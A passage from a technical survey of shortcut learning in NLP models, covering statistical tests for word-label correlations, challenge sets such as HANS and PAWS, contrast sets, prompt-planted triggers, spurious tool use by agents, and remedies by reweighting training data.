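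Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard statistical test instead, which takes account of how often the word occurs:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀ × (1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information about the label. Suppose a word occurs 400 times in a balanced three-label dataset, 240 of them in examples labeled "contradiction". Then p is 0.60 and p₀ is 0.33. The denominator is √(0.333 × 0.667 / 400) ≈ 0.0236, so z ≈ 0.267 / 0.0236 ≈ 11.3, which means the share is more than 11 standard errors above the level expected by chance.

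Testing a large vocabulary requires a strict threshold, because some words will correlate with a label by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested the 28,000 words of SNLI at a significance level of 1% divided by the number of words, which requires a z-statistic of about 5. A word that occurs 400 times reaches this threshold if 45% of its occurrences have the same label, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 36%.

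The table applies the formula to three words from the SNLI counts that Poliak and colleagues published, along with two invented ones.

| Word | Occurrences | Share with one label | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word in the example | 400 | 60% | 11.3 |
| "sleeping" | 108 | 88% | 12.1 |
| "Nobody" | 52 | 100% | 10.2 |
| "opposing" | 5 | 100% | 3.2 |
| A very common word | 10,000 | 37% | 7.8 |

PMI without smoothing would rank "Nobody" and "opposing" equally, although five occurrences are weak evidence. It would also rank the very common word near the bottom, although its correlation is almost certainly real. In SNLI, the words with the highest z for the neutral label are "for" and "to", which few people would have thought to check.

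There is some evidence that such weak cues affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI and compared the 50 words with the highest z for each label with the 50 with the lowest. The high-z words raised the model's probability for that label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural. The effect in a full sentence may therefore differ.

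The test also finds more cues in larger datasets. Gardner and colleagues imagine a worker who draws examples from an unbiased two-label source but rejects a share r of those in which a certain word occurs with one of the labels. Since the worker keeps all the examples in which the word occurs with the other label, that label's share of the word's occurrences rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − r). If r is 20%, the share is about 56%, however much data the worker collects. But z grows with the square root of the number of times the word occurs, from about 1.1 at 100 occurrences to about 11 at 10,000. An auditor should therefore look at the share as well as z, because z measures how certain a correlation is, not how much it could help a model.

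### Whether a word may predict a label

Gardner and colleagues argue that any such correlation is a fault in a test of language understanding. They define a *competency problem* as a task in which no single feature carries any information about the label. In their example, the word "amazing" usually signals praise in a film review, but it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and a competent reader works out the meaning from the whole text. They accept that someone who only wants an accurate review classifier should use the correlation, but they call it a red herring for anyone who wants to know whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment.

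Eisenstein replies that almost no natural data could meet this standard, even if nobody involved were biased. His toy reviews can illustrate this with some invented numbers. Suppose half the reviews are positive, and 10% of the reviews of each kind use negation. Favourable adjectives such as "delicious" then occur in 90% of positive reviews ("was delicious") and 10% of negative ones ("wasn't delicious"), so a favourable adjective predicts the label with 90% accuracy. For neither the adjective nor the negation to predict the label, exactly half of the reviews of each kind would have to use negation.

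Even in such balanced data, replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" would reverse the label, so a word can determine the label without predicting it. Eisenstein recommends concentrating on features that correlate with the label but that a writer could change without changing the label, as can happen with "pizza."

Joshi and colleagues regard negation, like word overlap, as a cue that a model needs. The premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", but nobody could identify the contradiction if "not" were blanked out. Negation correlates with contradiction partly because of crowd workers' habits and partly because of what negation means. Balancing the data can remove the effect of those habits, but a model must still learn to use negation.

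The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as spurious if adding it does not always produce the label, and they admit that, read strictly, this definition makes every feature in language spurious because context can always override it. Gardner and colleagues make an exception in their own data. They tested verb-preposition pairs on the task of deciding which word a phrase belongs to, as in "ate spaghetti with forks" and "ate spaghetti with meatballs". The pair "have" and "of" almost always goes with one answer, but they do not count it as an artifact because English grammar allows hardly any other.

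The remaining disagreement is mostly about what the dataset is for. Requiring that no single word correlate with the label is reasonable for a test of understanding, but too strict for training data. For an audit, the z-statistic works well for screening words. A word that has no correlation with the label cannot be a shortcut by itself, so someone who knows the task only has to judge the words that are correlated.

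### Searching for patterns nobody has listed

Counting words requires a list of features to count, and the list usually stops at single words or short phrases. One alternative is to start with a trained model and look for the words that influence it. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, do this in three steps:

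1. They rank words by attention score, a measure of how much weight a BERT-type model gives to each word when it forms its summary of the text.
2. They run the same model on a second dataset for the same task and keep the words that matter much more in the first. "Great" matters in reviews of both films and restaurants, whereas "Spielberg" matters only in reviews of films.
3. They replace each remaining word with near-synonyms. This is meant to remove words like "delicious", which matter only for restaurants but are legitimate there. If accuracy barely changes, they drop the word from the list.

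On Yelp's restaurant reviews, the share of the top 50 words that were real shortcuts rose from 18% after the first step to 56% after the third. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, it rose from 2% to 32%. The confirmed shortcuts include "burgers", "patio" and, for kitchen products, brand names such as Pyrex.

In the last step, replacing a word can make a sentence unnatural. Changing "bread" to "loaf" turned one negative prediction positive, but the new sentence contained the odd phrase "loaf I made fresh". The second step needs a comparison dataset without the same shortcut, which is hard to find when crowd workers followed similar instructions for both datasets, as they did for SNLI and MultiNLI. Ranking single words also cannot reveal shortcuts based on word overlap or sentence length.

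### UNMASK

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses GPT-4o to propose the patterns. The model reads small batches of training examples without their labels and describes surface patterns that recur in them. It also writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. One line, for instance, checks whether more than half the words in an example's shorter sentence also appear in its other sentence. Because the patterns are code, the system can run them on the whole dataset without calling GPT-4o again.

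GPT-4o produced 625 candidate patterns from 5,000 MultiNLI examples. Removing near-duplicates left 395. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each pattern's line of code matched its description and sent faulty code back for repair, which left 301. Removing patterns that had similar descriptions and applied to mostly the same examples left 172.

The system then tests each pattern against each label on one part of the data and repeats the test on the rest. It measures the association with an *odds ratio*, the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. It discards any pattern whose ratio is below 1.5 in either part. It then groups the remaining patterns that tend to occur together, keeps the best of each group and selects the ten with the highest scores for strength, coverage and precision.

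Up to this point the system has examined only the dataset. To find out whether a trained model uses a pattern, GPT-4o rewrites examples so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B works out the label of the new version without knowing the old one. If the model's probability for the associated label falls by more than three percentage points on average, and the drop is statistically significant, the system counts the pattern as one the model uses. Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Five of them show the range:

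| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average drop for BERT (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 6.8 | BERT only |
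| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 | Neither |

The system found word overlap and negation without anyone naming them in advance. Neither model seems to use the pattern with the highest odds ratio, and Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that models don't necessarily exploit strong correlations in a dataset. The general point is sound, but this example is weak evidence for it. Because the pattern is rare, the test had only 27 pairs of original and rewritten examples, against 421 for negation, and the average drop was almost as large as for negation. They estimate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. The differences between BERT and RoBERTa are better evidence, since both models were given the same examples.

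A human reviewer checked 100 of the rewrites and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. The system removes all the confirmed patterns in an example at once when it can, so the drop for each pattern is an upper limit on that pattern's own effect.

Film reviews test the method and bear on the dispute about "amazing". The system found ten patterns in each of two datasets, nearly all lists of words such as "superb" or "terrible", with average odds ratios of about 5. It had enough examples to test 13 of the 20 on BERT and confirmed none as shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava explain that such words express what the label measures. But a rewritten review has to express the same opinion in other words, and BERT probably recognises those too. The result therefore shows that BERT does not depend on those particular words, but not that it understands the review.

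The causal check cannot show whether a pattern is legitimate. On CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments, the system selected ten patterns and confirmed all of them for both models. Six involve the names of religious, racial or other groups and are clearly spurious. Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so a person still has to separate the legitimate patterns from the spurious ones.

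Ravuru and Srivastava also compared their patterns with the ten single words that PMI ranked highest on CivilComments, which were all insults. The patterns covered six of the eight demographic groups that the dataset's creators had marked, missing only "male" and "female". They then retrained BERT's final layer on data balanced for each set of features. Accuracy on the worst-performing group was 71.8% with the patterns and 64.8% with the PMI words. With a different remedy, it was 66.0% with the patterns and 69.3% with the PMI words, so better discovery of shortcuts does not always lead to a better model.

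The first half of the system can also audit data without a classifier to test. RewardBench2 is used to evaluate the models that score responses in chatbot training, and it consists of chatbot responses with a record of which ones are better. In its mathematics section, responses with the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had almost 23 times the odds of being preferred. In the section on staying focused, responses of more than 300 words were usually rejected. In the section on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the test, which could mean that the section has no such cues or that the system didn't propose the right ones.

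A full run on MultiNLI cost about $10 in language model fees. The discovery stages cost about $3 when repeated with gpt-oss-120b, a freely available model, and again found overlap, negation and length. The main limitation is that the system finds only patterns that a short line of code can detect. It would probably miss style shortcuts like the one in the beer reviews, because no simple test of the words separates formal from casual prose.

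## Testing whether a model relies on a shortcut

UNMASK's results for BERT and RoBERTa show that a model does not necessarily use every cue in its training data. To test whether a particular model relies on a shortcut, researchers change its inputs and check how its answers change. There are four common ways to do this.

| Test | What the tester does | Example | What a model using the shortcut does |
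|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge set | Writes new examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer | "The doctor was paid by the actor" with "The doctor paid the actor" | Answers "entailment" |
| Distractor sentence | Adds a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it | A sentence about someone else moving to a city, after a question about where Tesla moved | Takes its answer from the added sentence |
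| Label-flipping edit | Changes a few words so that the correct answer changes | "The actor paid the doctor" becomes "The doctor paid the actor" | Gives the same answer to both versions |
| Cue-only edit | Adds or removes the cue and keeps the correct answer | "and green is not red" at the end of a hypothesis | Changes its answer |

None of these tests requires access to the training data or the model's parameters. However, a model can fail them for reasons other than relying on a shortcut, so controls that help rule out those reasons are as important as the score.

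### HANS

HANS, the challenge set that McCoy and colleagues built, targets three shortcuts:

- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words.
- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced", which does not entail "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not entail "The artist slept".

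The subsequence shortcut is a special case of the first shortcut, and the constituent shortcut is a special case of the subsequence shortcut. MultiNLI contains 1,274 pairs that support the subsequence shortcut and only 72 that contradict it. For the constituent shortcut, it contains 1,004 supporting pairs and only 58 counterexamples.

For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all. They chose the vocabulary to keep every sentence plausible, because a model could otherwise reject a hypothesis such as "The book read the student" without looking at the premise. When a template depended on a particular verb's grammar, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI in the relevant constructions.

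BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. On HANS, which has only the labels "entailment" and "non-entailment", its accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the shortcut was right:

| Shortcut | Accuracy where the shortcut is right | Accuracy where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would give 50% everywhere, so scores far below that mean that BERT was consistently choosing "entailment". The six scores average 55%, which looks slightly better than guessing and hides this pattern. Anyone who uses HANS should therefore report the two columns separately.

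People also find HANS harder than MultiNLI. Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy on it, and three linguists averaged 97%. But unlike the models, the crowd workers were about as accurate on entailed pairs (75%) as on non-entailed pairs (77%), so their errors did not follow the shortcuts.

BERT's accuracy also varied among the examples testing each shortcut. It was right on 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", where the first sentence does not entail the second. It was never right when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise. McCoy and colleagues doubt that BERT lacked the necessary grammatical information, because the same pre-trained model does well at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. They think training on MultiNLI did too little to make BERT use that information.

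### PAWS

Word overlap causes the same problem in paraphrase identification, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" share every word but describe different journeys. Quora Question Pairs, a dataset of about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, has only about 1,000 pairs in which both questions use the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases.

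*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) is a challenge set of such pairs. A program swapped words of the same type within a sentence, such as two places or two adjectives, and a language model filtered out results that sounded unnatural. Human workers then corrected the grammar, and five raters judged each pair. The set includes only pairs on which at least four raters agreed. One version uses Quora questions and another uses Wikipedia sentences.

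They trained several models on the ordinary Quora pairs and then again with 11,988 PAWS pairs added:

| Model | Ordinary Quora test | PAWS, before adding pairs | PAWS, after adding pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| Decomposable attention | 87.8% | 33.3% | 67.4% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

About 31% of the Quora-based PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "paraphrase" would score about 31%. Before the extra training, BERT did hardly better than that. Afterwards it reached 85.0% and kept its 90.5% on the ordinary test, so its earlier failure came from a lack of examples. The bag-of-words model had failed the first test equally badly, but it learned almost nothing from the same examples because it uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words.

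Some of what models learned from the added pairs also helped them identify paraphrases in text from another source. Zhang and colleagues measured how well another network, DIIN, ranked paraphrases above other pairs, using the area under its precision-recall curve. Training on the Quora-based PAWS pairs raised its score on the Wikipedia-based pairs from 46.0% to 70.5%. Training on Wikipedia-based pairs instead gave 92.9%.

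### Distractor sentences

In SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, every answer is a span of words in a Wikipedia paragraph. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested whether models find the answer by looking for words that match the question. One question asks what city Tesla moved to in 1880, and the answer is Prague. Their method adds a misleading sentence to the paragraph:

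1. It changes names, numbers and other key words in the question, so that it asks about Tadakatsu in 1881.
2. It chooses a fake answer of the right type, here Chicago.
3. It combines the two into a statement, "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881."
4. Crowd workers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

The test adds a distracting sentence to the end of the paragraph. The average F1 score of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The human score also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but partly because the test tries up to five sentences for each question and keeps the one that gives the worst result. When several groups of people answer the same question, at least one will sometimes make a mistake even without a distractor. With a single sentence picked at random, the human score was 89.2, while the models' average was still only 46.6.

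To find out why the scores fell, Jia and Liang looked at the questions that their four main models answered correctly before the sentence was added and wrongly afterwards. In 96.6% of these cases, the model's new answer came from that sentence.

Even the models' successes may come partly from word matching. For one model, the question shared four consecutive words with the original paragraph in 41.5% of the cases where the model answered correctly despite the distractor, compared with 21.0% of the cases where it did not. A question that copies the paragraph's wording gives the right sentence an advantage over the fake one.

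### Edits that reverse the answer

In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a model reads a claim and a reason and must choose which of two assumptions connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) reports that BERT's best run scored 77%, close to the 80% average of people without training in the task.

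The word "not" was a cue to the correct assumption. In 64% of the examples, it appeared in only one of the two assumptions, and choosing that one was right 61% of the time. A version of BERT that was given only the assumptions, without the claim or the reason, reached 71% accuracy in its best run.

The two assumptions in each example support opposite conclusions, so negating the claim makes the other assumption correct. Niven and Kao added a copy of every test example with the claim negated, so each pair of assumptions appears twice with opposite answers. A model that looks only at the assumptions must make the same choice both times, so it is right exactly once and scores 50%, whatever words it relies on. BERT averaged 50% on this test, and its best run reached 53%.

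Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. The balanced test supports this for the models they trained, which had only 1,210 original training examples, but it doesn't show that BERT couldn't learn the task from better data. They also argue from the first set of results, where the 71% plus the small gains from showing BERT the reason or the claim comes to 77%. That argument is weaker because it combines the best runs of separately trained models, whose scores varied widely from run to run.

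Researchers can make similar edits by hand in other tasks. They take an ordinary test example and change as little as possible to reverse the label, such as turning "I would watch this again" into "I would never watch this again". A test set made of such edits is called a *contrast set*. The test is most informative when a model gets credit only for labelling both versions correctly. With two labels, a model that ignores every edit gets 50% of the sentences right but none of the pairs. A model that scores 80% on the originals and 80% on the edits may get anything from 60% to 80% of the pairs right, so the two scores alone don't show how often it missed the change.

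The edits can also introduce a new cue. If the writer always reverses a review by inserting "never", a model can use that word to label the edited versions. Niven and Kao's test avoids this problem for the assumptions because it includes every pair with both answers.

### Edits that change only the cue

If an edit leaves the correct answer unchanged, the model's answer should not change either. When it does, it is hard to tell whether the edited cue caused the change, because the edit may also have made the sentence longer or unnatural.

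A second edit can serve as a control. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) analyses NLI tests that add meaningless text to existing examples. One test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, and another adds "and false is not true". Both additions are odd and of similar length, but only the second contains a negation. If a model loses much more accuracy on the second, the negation probably explains the difference.

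When a test removes a cue, as UNMASK's rewritten film reviews do, other cues may still lead the model to the same answer. A large effect is therefore good evidence that the model uses the cue, but a small effect could mean that it has a substitute.

### Missing examples or a lasting weakness

A kind of model that fails on a challenge set may still be able to do the task, though people often take the failure as proof that it cannot. In the PAWS results, BERT failed until it was trained on some examples of the right kind. Liu and colleagues turned this into a general check called inoculation by fine-tuning. They take a model that has learned the original task, train it briefly on a small number of challenge examples, and then measure its accuracy on new examples from both the original and the challenge set.

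If the model does well on both the original and challenge sets after fine-tuning on a few challenge examples, the original training data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the model probably has a weakness that a few examples cannot fix. If the original score falls, the two sets conflict in some way, and the challenge set may have cues of its own.

| Challenge set | Challenge score after brief training | Original score |
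|---|---|---|
| Word overlap and negation (added phrases) | Most of the gap closes | Stays high |
| Spelling errors | Little change | Little change |
| Very long premises | Little change | Little change |
| Numerical reasoning | The gap closes | Falls |
| SQuAD with distractor sentences | About 60% of the gap closes | Falls |

For word overlap and negation, ESIM, a network from before BERT, closed more than 90% of the gap with only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MultiNLI. On spelling errors, even a version of ESIM that could read individual letters made little progress, so the weakness was not just a failure to recognise misspelled words.

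ESIM closed the whole gap on the numerical challenge set with 100 examples, which is far too few to teach arithmetic. The model had probably replaced one set of shortcuts with another. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could score more than 80% on that set. For instance, 35% of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those have the label "neutral".

*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports a similar conflict in a task whose premise is a table of facts. When RoBERTa was given between 100 and 300 altered examples, its accuracy rose on the altered test examples and fell on the original ones.

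The method needs a reasonable balance of labels. In one of the NLI tests, every example is a contradiction, so a model can score 100% by always answering "contradiction", and researchers can't tell from that score why it failed before.

A closed gap shows only that the model could learn to handle the challenge examples, so its design was not the obstacle. The model may still have been using a shortcut before the extra training, because a shortcut can survive when the training data lacks counterexamples. Success after the extra training also does not prove that the model has learned the intended task.

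Jia and Liang retrained a model with distractor sentences in its training paragraphs, and its F1 score on the distractor test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they changed the test by putting the distractors at the beginning of the paragraph instead of the end and using different fake answers, the score fell to 39.2. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

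The equivalent experiment on HANS had more mixed results. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MultiNLI, about 8% of its original size, and BERT's accuracy rose to nearly 100% on every part of HANS. They then repeated the training without certain sentence types and tested BERT on those:

| Sentence type left out of the added pairs | BERT trained on MultiNLI only | BERT with the other HANS-like pairs added |
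|---|---|---|
| "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" does not entail "The banker called the tourists" | 18% | 84% |
| "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor" does not entail "The senator saw the actor" | 1% | 93% |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors" | 100% | 0% |

BERT learned something general about the first two types, which have relative clauses. The last type shows a new shortcut. The added pairs still included passive premises that did not entail their hypotheses, and BERT seems to have learned that a passive premise always means non-entailment.

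McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on a separate dataset of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. On pairs where both sentences use the same words but the first does not entail the second, adding HANS-like examples to the training data raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues suspect that length mattered because most HANS sentences are short. Testing on sentence types absent from the added data is therefore a better check than testing on new sentences from the same templates.

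### Shortcuts planted in the prompt

A chatbot can do many of these tasks from instructions, without fine-tuning on a labelled dataset, which makes any shortcut harder to trace. Developers of the leading models seldom publish their training data, so a tester usually cannot count the counterexamples in it or check whether it includes the test.

One way to test whether a model relies on a shortcut is to plant one in the few labelled examples given in a prompt for in-context learning. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, gave models four examples of a task such as judging film reviews. They added a meaningless trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut", to every example with one label. They also added it to test examples with a different label, so that a model following the trigger would be wrong.

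With the word as a trigger, the accuracy of GPT2-large on one set of film reviews fell from 63% to 22%, well below chance. Accuracy changed by less than 7 percentage points when the trigger appeared only in the prompt, and by less than 4 when it appeared only in the test examples. The drop therefore came from the link between the trigger and the label.

Models also used less artificial cues as shortcuts, such as writing style when the examples with one label were in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible. In a prompt with eight examples, a trigger in one example reduced performance more than a trigger in four. This is hard to explain if the models gradually built up evidence from the examples. They may instead have matched the test input to the one example that resembled it and copied its label.

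Tang and colleagues also report that larger models rely on such shortcuts more. They tested four sizes of OPT, a family of models from Meta. These are the averages over their four datasets:

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy without triggers | Drop with the word (points) | Drop with the sentence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1% | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 5.4 | 30.9 |
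| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| 13 billion | 90.0% | 18.9 | 32.9 |

The evidence for an effect of scale is weaker than that conclusion suggests. With the word as the shortcut, only the largest model stands out. With the sentence as the shortcut, the average drop barely changes with size, and on product reviews the largest model had the smallest drop of the four. Tang and colleagues also compare two sizes of GPT-2, but the smaller one already performed at about chance, so its performance had little room to drop. All of these models are very small by current standards.

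The prompt's examples don't fully specify the task, so it is also debatable whether following the trigger is a mistake. A sensible reader would still judge a review by its meaning, because people know what reviews are for. The test measures whether a model uses that knowledge.

Yuan and colleagues alter the test examples instead of the prompt. Their collection of tests, Shortcut Suite, covers several types of shortcut, mainly in NLI, with some tests of sentiment and paraphrase. It includes the added negations that lowered GPT-4's accuracy. They found that adding a few solved examples to the prompt was not enough to prevent shortcuts, and suggest that asking the model to reason step by step may help more.

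Shortcuts in prompted models can involve sentence structure as well as particular words. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) looks at spurious correlations between a sentence's grammatical form and its subject area. For example, if training questions about geography usually shared one sentence pattern, a model could use the pattern to decide what kind of answer to give. A tester could check for this by keeping the pattern and changing the words, or by asking the same question in a different form.

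### Old tests and new models

HANS, PAWS and the SQuAD distractors exposed shortcuts in models from 2017 to 2019, but those results do not show how a current model would score. Models such as BERT learned the overlap shortcut while training on MultiNLI, and a chatbot may never have been trained that way. All three test sets have also been public for years, so a current model may have learned from them. Even a perfect score would not show whether the model had learned to reason about word order or had only learned the test examples.

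Generating new examples with a program does not fully solve this problem. CLADDER, released in 2023, generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect and supplies probabilities for calculating the answers. Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions for *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) and found that the program repeats the same patterns each time. For example, many questions about the average effect of a treatment can be answered by comparing only the first two probabilities. For questions about collider bias, a type of misleading correlation, the answer depends only on whether the question uses "affects" or "does not affect".

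Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier, on features such as question length, the presence of certain words and the order of the numbers. It scored 87%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, scored 84% when it answered directly and 93% when it reasoned first.

Clarke and colleagues then removed the background conditions and the description of what causes what, which a formal solution requires. Five leading models lost at most 4.2 points. Without some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. The researchers conclude that the models most likely learned CLADDER's patterns from copies of its data, though they could not check the models' training data.

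Removing information is a weaker test than it appears. It shows that a model can often reach the right answer without the missing part, but the model may still use that part when it is there. Someone who knew the subject could often guess the causal structure from the probabilities in the question. The results for different types of question also fit the explanation unevenly:

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-4 | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning first |
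|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 62.5% | 69.7% |
| What would have happened otherwise, by fixed rules | 48.6% | 67.1% | 93.4% |

A model that had learned CLADDER's patterns should do best on the collider questions, but GPT-5.6 Sol did worst on them. The surface features don't help the random forest on the questions in the last row, yet GPT-5.6 Sol answered nearly all of them correctly. GPT-4 missed a third. Newer models have mostly overcome this older failure, and the shortcuts Clarke and colleagues identified cannot explain the improvement.

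Their results on CounterBench, a separate set of similar questions, are harder to dismiss. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52%, about the same as guessing, even when it reasoned first. The random forest, trained only on CLADDER, scored 79%. CounterBench must therefore contain some of the same surface cues as CLADDER, and the leading models do not seem to use them. Neither learned shortcuts nor sound causal reasoning fully explains such a large gap in scores between the two tests.

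Some recent models are also still sensitive to wording that should not matter. Clarke and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 each question 100 times, then removed one token at a time. It answered one question correctly every time, but almost always got it wrong after they removed "hard" from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question about different things correctly only 8% of the time, even with no tokens removed.

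### False cues for using a tool

An AI agent that can search the web or run code may learn to use these tools in response to an irrelevant cue. A test that checks only the final answer can miss this, since the agent can ignore a useless search result and still answer correctly.

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced this behaviour on purpose. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual questions suited to web search, and half were maths problems suited to running code. In one experiment, they put a fake web-index label in front of every factual question, then gave the model new maths problems with and without the label.

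| | Searches without the label | Searches with it | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.9% | 40.1% | 84.4% | 83.0% |
| Harder maths problems (DeepMath) | 2.7% | 22.6% | 54.0% | 53.4% |

Accuracy fell by about one point, while the share of searches rose by 39 and 20 points. A model trained the same way but without the labels hardly reacted to them. Other cues reduced accuracy more. After the model was trained with an instruction to put the final answer inside a pair of tags, including that instruction with the school problems raised its share of searches by 9.5 points and lowered its accuracy by 12 points.

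In the reverse experiment, Yang and colleagues put code-related labels on the maths questions, but the model ran hardly any more code on factual ones. They attribute this to how well the model had learned each task. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%.

A further experiment swapped the cues, putting code-related labels on the factual questions. The model again learned to search well, but the labels increased its searches on maths problems by at most 3.5 points. A false cue therefore seems to work only if the model has learned to use the tool and the cue is related in meaning to the tool. If so, agents could become more open to this kind of shortcut as they become more capable. This is a guess, because the study compared two tools in one model and did not compare weaker models with stronger ones.

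The strength of the correlation also mattered. Yang and colleagues used the answer-tag instruction as the cue and varied how often it appeared with factual questions in training. At 80%, the cue still increased searches on the harder maths problems by 11.7 points, but at 70% it did not increase them. They trained each version only once, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

Another experiment also rewarded the agent for its choice of tool. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary call reduced the agent's reward by half the value of a correct answer. Searches on maths problems fell almost to zero, with or without the cue, and accuracy did not fall. Since these problems almost never require a search, an agent that had stopped searching altogether would do just as well on this test. A fuller test would also include factual questions without the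 cue, where the agent should still search.

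## Changing or reweighting the training examples

The simplest ways to remedy a shortcut are to add, remove or reweight training examples. Auxiliary supervision is worth the extra effort only if it works better than these methods.

MultiNLI has 2,158 pairs that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. A designer can balance them by deleting 1,897 supporting pairs, writing 1,897 new counterexamples, or giving each supporting pair about an eighth of a counterexample's weight. In all three cases, the overlap rule becomes no better than guessing on such pairs. But deletion discards 88% of the supporting pairs, and weighting makes the model depend heavily on 261 examples, about half of which the negation shortcut also gets right.

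### Filtering and adding counterexamples

When nobody knows what the shortcut is, designers can use a weak model to find examples to delete. The model may be small, briefly trained, or given only part of the input. Designers assume that a shortcut is enough to solve the examples this model gets right, and they delete some or all of them. This assumption is crude, since a weak model can also get an example right because it is easy.

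Adding counterexamples keeps all the data, but someone has to know the shortcut and decide how many to write. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, studied how that number depends on the shortcut. They first trained models on questions that several shortcuts could answer, then tested them on questions where only one worked. On SQuAD, models relied more on looking in the first sentence of the passage than on matching words or finding the only name or date of the right type. On RACE, a set of exam questions with four options each, they relied more on a single telltale word than on word overlap.

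They then trained BERT on sets of fixed size (5,000 questions for SQuAD and 4,000 for RACE) and varied the share of counterexamples to one shortcut at a time. The table gives the share at which BERT scored equally well on counterexamples and ordinary examples.

| Shortcut | Dataset | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is in the first sentence | SQuAD | 70% |
| Option contains the telltale word | RACE | 80% |
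| Option shares the most words with the passage and question | RACE | 90% |
| Answer is in the sentence most like the question | SQuAD | Almost no share was enough |
| Answer is the only name or date of the right type | SQuAD | Almost no share was enough |

These shares are higher than the 50% that removes the shortcut's first gradient in the two-feature example because that example has only two labels. With four options, a rule that carries no information is still right about a quarter of the time, so balance takes roughly 75% counterexamples. Beyond that point, scores on ordinary examples fell, perhaps because a rule such as "avoid the first sentence" had become useful.

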